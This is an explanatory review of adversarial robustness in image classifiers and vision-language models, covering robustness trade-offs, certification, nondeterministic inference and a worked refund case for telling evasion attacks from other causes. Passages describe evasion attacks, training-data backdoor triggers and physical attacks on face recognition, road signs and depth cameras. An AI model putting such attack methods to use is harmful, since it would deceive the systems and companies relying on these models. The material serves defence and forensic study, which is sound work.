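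If the first component is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error of at most τ has robust accuracy of at most τp/(1 − p). More training data cannot change this limit, which comes from the task itself. But the argument does not show that photographs are like this task. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and that it began to reduce clean accuracy as the training set grew.

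Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that robustness need not reduce accuracy on real images. They found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a CIFAR-10 test image and a training image of another class was 0.220, or 56 shades, whereas the usual attack budget is 8 shades. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r, because the altered input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class.

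That classifier requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, but Yang and colleagues measured only a finite set of images. This gap is serious because separation in a sample cannot rule out the trade-off. Among 50,000 inputs sampled from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, any two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞ distance, yet an attacker needs a budget of only 0.108. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on new data, but they expect close images of different classes to be rare. They blame the trade-off on current training methods, which generalise poorly from the training images, and report that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the problem.

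A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm can learn one with 100% clean accuracy. But any learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family, hardly better than guessing. These tasks are constructed too, so it remains unclear how much of the accuracy lost on photographs better training could recover.

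### More data and more computation

The most detailed study of scale comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink with scale. The last does not, although better synthetic images reduce it.

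The fit suggested that earlier networks were too large and trained on too little data. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous record holder beat it by about one point of robust accuracy using the same computation. With more computation, another network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹. These predictions are uncertain because they extend so far beyond the data, but each further point of robust accuracy already takes far more computation than the last.

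Some of the remaining errors may come from the test images rather than the network. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 try to classify the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges saw the same object as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three judges from the team are a very small sample, but the result shows that a budget of eight shades can change what a small image depicts when the attacker targets a robust network.

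*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of scale without adversarial training. It tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against noise, masks, ordinary corruptions and changes of style. On average, ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. None of the attacks searched for a worst case, so these gains may not protect a model from PGD.

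*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether vision-language models, most of them small, resist altered images better when they use more computation to answer. The extra computation helped substantially when training had prepared the model for such images, but better results on ordinary data did not necessarily carry over to adversarial data.

### Robustness in one norm and in another

Adversarial training prepares a model for the perturbations that the inner search is allowed to make. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the search change a single component by 128 shades, while an ℓ∞ budget of eight shades limits the change in each component to eight. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that networks trained with PGD are robust mainly to the types of attack used in their training.

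Two linear classifiers illustrate the reason. The first uses a single component with a weight of 1 and has a score 0.2 from zero. The second averages 3,072 components and has a score 0.02 from zero.

| Classifier | Smallest ℓ∞ change that flips it | Smallest ℓ2 change that flips it |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.2 (51 shades) | 0.2 |
| Average of 3,072 components | 0.02 (5 shades) | 1.11 |

The classifier that depends on a single component is ten times as robust in ℓ∞ as the one that averages all the components, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every component at once. The averaging classifier is more than five times as robust in ℓ2, because an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can spend it all on the one component that the other classifier depends on.

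Training against one type of perturbation sometimes also protects against another. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept fairly good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.5, which were large enough to confuse people. But they measured this accuracy with PGD, and a stronger attack could find more flips.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't rule out that a better attack would succeed. Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one whose resistance to small input changes can be proved. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each component of many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and outputs the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

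Suppose the original classifier outputs A on a noisy copy of x with probability p, which is above one half. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts every noisy copy by δ. The guarantee has to hold for every possible classifier, including the one for which the probability of A falls fastest. Cohen and colleagues proved that this worst classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its output therefore depends only on the position along δ, and the noise in that direction follows a one-dimensional normal distribution.

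Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function. If A receives a share p of the noisy copies, the flat boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. The attacker brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length. A's share is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive, so the certified radius is

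R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce A's share from 99% to about 91% at worst. The formula also holds for more than two classes, because a class with over half of the copies always wins. A sharper version also uses the runner-up's share, and no proof can give a larger radius without more information about the original classifier.

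On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of size c can have an ℓ2 length of up to c√3072, or about 55.4c. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 1.163/55.4, or about 5.4 shades, short of the usual eight. Covering eight shades with the same noise would require p to be about 0.99975, so at most one noisy copy in 4,000 could get a different answer. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the same radius covers less than one shade per component. Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which partly makes up for this.

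More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the copies harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least the one shown.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
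| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Even a radius of 3.0 covers a change of only about two shades per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image. Normally distributed noise gives certificates only for ℓ2 distances. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended the method to regions of other shapes, but others have proved limits on what smoothing can do.

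### How certain the value of p is

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on a sample. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then classified 100,000 new copies to estimate its share. From this they computed a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p at most 0.1% of the time. They calculated the radius from this bound instead of the observed share. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

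For σ = 0.5, if the model answers A on 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.163 to about 1.145. If it answers A on 99 of 100 copies, the bound is 0.911 and the radius is 0.67. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 1.91.

The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. Certifying 1,000 images would therefore produce at most one such error on average. Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics processor, while an ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

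The proof applies to the exact smoothed classifier, which a deployed system only approximates with a finite number of copies. If an attacker brings A's share close to one half, the system may abstain even though the perturbation is within the radius. The test that Cohen and colleagues use for predictions limits how often the system returns a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

### Verifying a network with intervals

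Formal verification analyzes the network itself, and interval propagation is one of the simplest methods. It starts with the range of values each input component can take, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for the margin. If that whole range is above zero, no allowed perturbation flips the answer.

Consider a small network with two inputs, three hidden units and two classes. ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise.

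- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- margin of A over B = h₁ − h₂ − h₃

At (0.60, 0.50), the hidden values are 1.7, 1.6 and 0, so the margin is 0.1 and the answer is A. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, x₁ lies between 0.59 and 0.61 and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51. The smallest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.59 + 0.49 = 1.67, and the largest possible h₂ is 0.61 + 2 × 0.51 = 1.63. The input to the third unit stays negative, so h₃ stays at 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.04, which certifies that no change within the budget can flip the answer.

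| Budget | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of h₃ | Lower bound on margin | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.67 to 1.73 | 1.57 to 1.63 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 1.61 to 1.79 | 1.51 to 1.69 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 1.52 to 1.88 | 1.42 to 1.78 | 0 to 0.02 | −0.28 | −0.04 |

No flip exists at a budget of 0.03, but the method cannot prove this. h₁ is lowest when both inputs are low, and h₂ is highest when both are high. These cannot happen together, but the intervals don't record which inputs produced each value, so the method allows for both at once. A negative bound therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can flip the answer, as in the third row, or cannot, as in the second.

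The error grows with depth. Suppose a layer replaces x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and its units stay active. Applying the layer twice returns the original x and y, but each application makes the intervals √2 times as wide. After 20 such layers, the output equals the input, but the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

Other methods bound how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input, then multiply these bounds to get one for the whole network. Johnson and Rim explain that the product is usually too large, because the direction one layer amplifies most is rarely the one the next layer amplifies most. Developers can train a network to keep these bounds small, but this restricts the network more than robustness requires and reduces its accuracy.

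An exact verifier considers whether each ReLU is on or off. With a budget of 0.03 in the example, no unit can switch, so the margin is x₁ − x₂ and its minimum is 0.04. With a budget of 0.06, the third unit can be on or off, which gives two cases to check. Fifty undecided units give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, although a good verifier can exclude many together.

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact verification methods had worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the outputs of internal units), and only when training had made them easier to verify. Faster methods such as interval propagation, which sometimes fail to prove a guarantee that is true, had not worked at the scale of ImageNet either. In 2025, Mu and Lim wrote that verification still typically takes too much computation for large models.

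### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Interval propagation and smoothing both give worst-case guarantees, since they cover every perturbation within the radius, although a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Probabilistic robustness is weaker. In the definition that Mu and Lim discuss, an input passes if the model gives a wrong answer on at most a small share κ of neighbours drawn uniformly from within the radius.

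The earlier linear classifier with weights of ±0.01 would pass a probabilistic test at eight shades for any practical κ, even though an attacker could flip its output with a change of five shades.

Sampling also limits what a tester can conclude. If 10,000 random neighbours all receive the right answer, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that less than 0.07% of the neighbours are misclassified. But Mu and Lim note that even a small MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, so about 7 × 10¹⁹⁶ adversarial examples could remain. Such a probabilistic guarantee is useful against sensor noise if the real noise resembles the sampled noise, but it gives little protection against an attacker who searches for misclassified neighbours.

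### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one input, one norm and one radius. Turning a photograph by a few degrees or brightening it by 20 shades can take it far outside a certified ℓ∞ radius of eight shades, though a person would still recognise the object. A certificate for pixels also does not rule out flips caused by rewording a question, because rewording is not a small change in any of these norms.

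A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every image "frog" has an unlimited certified radius but is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy counts a prediction only if it is both certified and correct, but a user with a new image usually has no label to check the prediction against.

A label that is correct for the original image can become wrong within the certified radius if the perturbation changes what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images of this kind. A certificate covering changes of up to eight shades would guarantee that the network kept the original label on them, even though people no longer see that object.

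## How to tell an evasion attack from other causes

A certificate can rule out a flip in advance, but most large models have none, so people usually look for the cause after two answers have contradicted each other. Suppose a delivery company uses a vision-language model to decide whether a photo shows a damaged parcel. On Monday a customer sends a photo and the model answers "no". On Tuesday the customer sends what looks like the same photo, the model answers "yes", and the company pays a refund. The customer may have altered the second photo to get the money, but several other causes could explain the two answers. The company can test for each cause, starting with those that take only a few more queries to check.

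### Running each photo again

Sampling alone can make a model give different answers to the same photo on different runs. To check for this, the company can send each photo 20 times, alternating between the two so that both are tested under the same conditions. If each photo gets "yes" in about half of its runs, sampling is enough to explain the contradiction. If the first gets "yes" twice and the second 18 times, chance affects the individual answers, but the difference between the photos matters too. If the first always gets "no" and the second always gets "yes", sampling is not a plausible cause. Even if every answer were a coin toss, the probability of that result would be below one in a trillion.

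Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) removes sampling randomness, but the answers can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions changes between identical requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user who sends the same request twice can get different rounding errors. Running the same batch again gives the same result every time.

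To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

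A few reruns can miss a rare branch like this one. It takes about 370 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a continuation that occurs eight times in 1,000. A company that controls its own server can avoid the problem by fixing both sources of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed makes the sampling repeatable, but removing the numerical differences requires batch-invariant software. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that this feature is starting to appear in the programs people use to run language models.

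The model's probabilities also help show whether rounding could be responsible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several types of processor, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding could therefore easily reverse a "yes" with a probability of 0.52, but hardly one with a probability of 0.99. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly found that differences were rare and occurred mostly at a small number of token positions in thousands of outputs from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds.

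High confidence in the final word is less reassuring if the model reasons at length before answering, because an early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7B reasoning model with greedy decoding. Changing the number and type of processors and the batch size altered the model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

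### Comparing the set-ups

The photos arrived on different days, so the model or the software around it may have changed in between. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model with a new version without announcing it or changing the name. OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides an identifier, the system fingerprint, to help them notice changes.

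The same model weights can produce different results. *Verifying LLM Inference* mentions that the same open model has performed differently at different providers, and suggests that the causes include quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, and the template that wraps the user's message. The company should also compare the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), any earlier conversation, and how its own software resizes and compresses photos.

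The test is to run both photos under both set-ups. If both get "no" under Monday's set-up and "yes" under Tuesday's, the set-up explains the contradiction. If each photo keeps its own answer under both, the photos explain it. Monday's photo may also get "no" under both set-ups while Tuesday's photo gets "yes" only under Tuesday's, for example because a new compression setting pushes only Tuesday's photo across the decision boundary.

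The company can find out which part of the set-up is responsible by changing one part at a time. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) used this design for language models that generate text by diffusion. It varied the number format, the type of processor and the batch size separately, with the random seeds and software versions fixed. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the company cannot compare it with the current one. It can only check whether the photos still get different answers from the current version.

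### Checking whether the right answer changed

The second photo may show something that the first does not. If it includes a torn corner that lay just outside the first picture, both answers are correct and there is no flip. Subtracting one photo from the other and brightening the result will show where they differ.

People who don't know about the dispute should judge each photo separately. Someone who sees both photos will look for a difference, and someone who expects fraud will be more suspicious. To avoid raising suspicion in a study of fake web pages, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) did not tell their 126 participants that it was about phishing (*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*). If independent judges say "not damaged" for the first photo and "damaged" for the second, the change in the model's answer is probably justified. If they disagree with each other about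 both photos, the question may have no clear answer, in which case the model's contradiction reflects the same uncertainty.

### Adding random changes of the same size

If both photos show an intact parcel, Monday's photo may lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change could flip the answer. To check this, the company can take the difference between the photos, reverse the sign of each component at random, and add the result to Monday's photo. The randomized difference has the same size as the original in every Lp norm, except where pixel values must be clipped to stay within their allowed range. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often random changes of this size flip the answer.

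A 336-by-336-pixel photo has 338,688 components. If the boundary is nearly flat, the flip rate depends on the distance to the boundary relative to the ℓ2 length of the difference between the photos.

| Distance to the boundary, as a share of the difference's length | Random changes that flip the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% |
| 0.2% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 3 in a billion |

A flip rate of 12% or 28% means the photo lies very near the boundary, so an accidental change is enough to explain the new answer. If none of 1,000 attempts produced a flip, we could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. An accidental change would then be an unlikely cause, but the boundary could still be as close as 0.5% of the difference's length.

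The company should add the random changes to Monday's photo, because the result for Tuesday's can be misleading. An attacker who stops searching as soon as the model's answer flips leaves the altered photo barely past the decision boundary. Random changes to Tuesday's photo might then often restore the old answer, even though they almost never flip the answer for Monday's.

For text, the equivalent is to make many harmless edits of the same kind and extent, such as other typos or synonyms, and count how often the answer changes. As the tests of prompt format showed, some models change their answers so readily that one contradictory pair is weak evidence of a deliberate attack.

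### Reproducing ordinary processing

Real disturbances are rarely as patternless as random noise. Blurring, darkening and compression change neighbouring pixels together, so they can change an answer that random noise would not. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) describes a phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages. Mild blurring, darkening, brightening, noise, covering and shifting reduced the detector's success at matching pages to the right brand by 1.2% to 4.3%, and stronger versions reduced it by 4.1% to 6.7%.

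In the parcel case, a messaging app may have shrunk and recompressed Tuesday's photo. The company can process Monday's photo the way the app probably would and compare the result with Tuesday's, pixel by pixel. If the two match closely and the model answers "yes" to both, ordinary processing explains how the flip happened.

If the company does not know which steps to try, it can shift the difference pattern by a few pixels and add it to Monday's photo again. A general darkening will have nearly the same effect after the shift, while a pattern computed for the exact pixels of one photo will usually be much less effective. Neither this test nor an exact match with a compression setting rules out intent, because the customer could have tried several settings and sent the photo that worked.

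### Looking for a backdoor

A backdoor takes the most work to test for, because the company may need to examine the training data or obtain another model. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor attack of this kind to Gu and colleagues in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch, the trigger, to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a chosen class.

To look for a backdoor, the company can copy the suspicious part of Tuesday's photo onto about 200 unrelated photos of intact parcels, then test them on its own model and on a model someone else trained on different data. If the company's model answers "yes" to nearly all of them and the other model to hardly any, the pattern is probably a trigger. A perturbation computed for one photo should change few of the answers. A universal perturbation could change many, but it would be more likely than a backdoor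 trigger to work on the second model too.

The result can wrongly rule out a backdoor or wrongly suggest one. A backdoor trigger will also work on the second model if both models learned from the same poisoned data. Some triggers change with the input, so copying one onto another photo does nothing. A model can also learn a trigger that nobody planted. If most photos of damaged parcels in the training data came from one depot whose camera prints a small logo in the corner, the model may treat the logo as a sign of damage. To tell this apart from a backdoor, someone has to find out where the photos with the logo came from and whether their labels were falsified.

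Vassilev and colleagues describe automatic methods that reconstruct a trigger from the model, but these assume the trigger was in a fixed place in the poisoned images. Methods that look for unusual groups in the training data work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it. Retraining may not help, because some backdoors survive when a developer retrains the last few layers on clean data. A trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that Wenger and colleagues used as triggers when they poisoned face-recognition systems.

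### Signs that favour an attack

Ruling out other causes makes an attack more likely, but some findings support it directly. One is that random changes of the same size almost never flip the output. Apart from ordinary processing, the innocent explanation for such a flip is that the service receives so many near-duplicate pairs that a few will flip by accident. If one pair in 10,000 does, a service that receives a million pairs will have about 100 accidental flips. An investigator who hears only about those 100 may find each of them hard to explain by chance.

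Another sign of an attack is that the difference between the photos points in the direction of the model's gradient, as measured by cosine similarity. For a random change to a photo with 338,688 components, the similarity is typically about 0.002 above or below zero, whereas a single step of the fast gradient sign method typically reaches about 0.8. But even an accidental flip will show some alignment, because any change that flips the answer must reduce the margin. With a flat boundary, the cosine similarity is at least the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the change. If that distance is 0.5% of the change's length, an accidental flip has a similarity of at least 0.005, which is almost three standard deviations above zero for random changes.

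When the model is close to linear, the gradient test and the random-noise test measure nearly the same thing. A change much longer than the distance to the boundary can be more closely aligned with the gradient than it needs to be to cross the boundary, and that excess alignment is the useful evidence. A sender whose change shows little or no alignment may still be an attacker, because they may have used a substitute model with a different gradient, or no gradient at all. The company can compare the change with the gradients of a few public models, but it cannot check every substitute.

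A run of similar earlier queries may show that someone was searching for an input that evades the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Slides for the 2023 talk *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

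Similar queries also have harmless causes, such as a phone that resends a failed upload, a customer who takes several photos, or the company's own staff running an invariance test. Resent uploads are identical, and repeated photos vary in no particular order. An attacker searching for the smallest change that flips the model's output tends to leave a series of altered copies, on both sides of the decision boundary, that get closer and closer to the original. Not finding this pattern is only weak evidence against an attack, because an adversarial example built on another model may need only one query, and an attacker can divide the search among many accounts.

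Finally, the sender may have something to gain. Vassilev and colleagues mention a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the ID.me face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. His motive is clear, but in the parcel case every customer gains from a "yes", so a motive alone is not suspicious. Repeated photos also tend to flip from "no" to "yes", but this is not suspicious either, since customers who got a "yes" the first time have no reason to send another. The company would learn more from the original file, the editing history or a record of how the second photo was made.

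### Automatic detectors

An automatic detector looks for statistical traces of an attack and rejects inputs that have them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten early detection methods and bypassed all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know the detector was there. They also concluded that the properties people had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. An attacker who expects one of the tests above can likewise include it in the search for an adversarial input.

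*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt such detectors. Suppose a model with a detector is robust up to a distance ε, meaning it answers correctly on the original input and, for each altered copy within ε, either answers correctly or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn this model into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2.

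1. Give the altered input to the model. If the model accepts it, use the model's answer.
2. If the model rejects it, search within ε/2 of the altered input for any input that the model accepts, and use the answer to that one.

The search can always succeed, because the model accepts the original input, which is within ε/2 of the altered copy. Any accepted input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered copy, so it is within ε of the original, where every accepted answer is correct.

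The argument lets us compare claims about detectors with known results for classifiers. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of eight shades would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at four shades. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely defeated many of the detectors.

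This does not prove that good detectors are impossible. The search in step 2 is impractical for a neural network, so the argument shows only that if a good detector exists, so does a robust classifier that needs no more training data. Tramèr doubts the 12 detectors also because nobody knows how to gain robustness by using that much computation on each answer. The argument is about attackers who search for the detector's worst case. A detector may still catch careless attackers, who could be most of those a company meets.

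When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it performs as advertised. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of other inputs. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 inputs.

| | Attacks | Other inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| No alarm | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
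| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. If attackers learn to avoid the detector and it catches only 10% of attacks, about 0.5% of the alarms would be correct.

An alarm is still useful alongside other evidence. Suppose a run of similar queries comes before half of all attacks but only 1% of other inputs. Of the 2,088 alarms, 45 attacks and about 20 other inputs would follow such a run, so about 69% of these alarms would be attacks. This calculation assumes that alarms and runs of similar queries are independent within each group, attacks and other inputs. If the same harmless habit, such as repeatedly sending heavily compressed photos, causes both, the true figure is lower.

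### What real attackers do

The best-documented evidence from a deployed system comes from the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. According to Draganovic and colleagues, who worked with pages from such a detector, it compares a page's appearance with that of known brands' websites. It marks the page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's site without being one of the brand's real sites, and treats it as harmless if the resemblance is low. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts.

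The 100 cropped, masked or blurred pages mentioned earlier were 2.2% of the 4,600 from this uncertain group, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how common such pages are. According to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, so most of the detector's difficulties did not come from attempts to evade it. The researchers looked closely at only a small part of the remaining pages.

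If the 2.2% figure were correct, the invented detector from the base-rate example would raise 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones on these 4,600 pages. Half of its alarms would be correct, instead of 4%, because attacks are more common among uncertain pages than among all inputs. Real detectors would probably do worse, since these pages are the hardest to judge.

The way the pages were selected also limits what they show about attackers' methods. Analysts receive a page only if the detector is unsure about it, so they would not have seen a page if an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that it was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They say they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

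Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. The failures included pages without logos, pages with recoloured logos, and pages without the login forms that some detectors look for. One page showed the name "facebook" in capital letters and a different font. The researchers also tested small computed perturbations, but they made these themselves.

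Some of the failures had causes other than evasion. Companies change their logos and page layouts, so a detector with an old list of brands may fail to recognise even a faithful copy. A missing logo is ambiguous because the page's maker may have left it out to evade a detector or just made a poor copy.

Some of the pages that got past the detector also fooled most of the study's 126 participants, including experts in information technology, but most participants easily recognised others as fake. Only the convincing pages fit the usual idea of an adversarial example, and they fit it only loosely, because people are deceived about who made the page, while the detector fails to identify which brand it imitates.

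Research on network intrusion detection systems reports something similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. Attackers normally can't see the model's parameters, the systems do not answer outsiders' queries, and changes to network traffic must not break it. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

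An attacker who can evade a model in isolation may still fail against the whole system. The slides by Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the system does not return its result immediately.

### Demonstrations by researchers

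Researchers have shown that more sophisticated attacks can work on commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues list a universal bypass of Cylance's malware detector and an attack on Proofpoint's email protection that used a substitute model. Palo Alto Networks reported attacks on detectors of malicious network traffic. None of these led to a known attack by criminals. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. It acknowledges the objection that real attackers don't work this way, but argues that they could try random changes instead and keep the best ones.

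Attacks on cameras have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Most patterns that change each pixel by only one shade don't, so researchers have used visible objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system fail to recognize the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

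A recent example concerns the judgement of distance. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), published in September, black and white stripes can mislead systems that estimate depth from two cameras. Such a system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

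Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B is the distance between them and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, a point ten metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the point is on a pattern that repeats every three pixels, the system may match it to the next stripe and measure a shift of 15 pixels, which puts it at eight metres.

The Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers demonstrated the problem and tested their defences in simulations and at a controlled test site, not in traffic. Conventional depth algorithms produced the same error, so the weakness is not limited to learned models.

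Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the error can also happen naturally, for example when a camera faces the regular stripes of a fence. The measured error could be the same whether the cause was natural or an attack. If a car braked for no visible reason, an investigator would have to find out what had been in front of the cameras and whether somebody had put it there.
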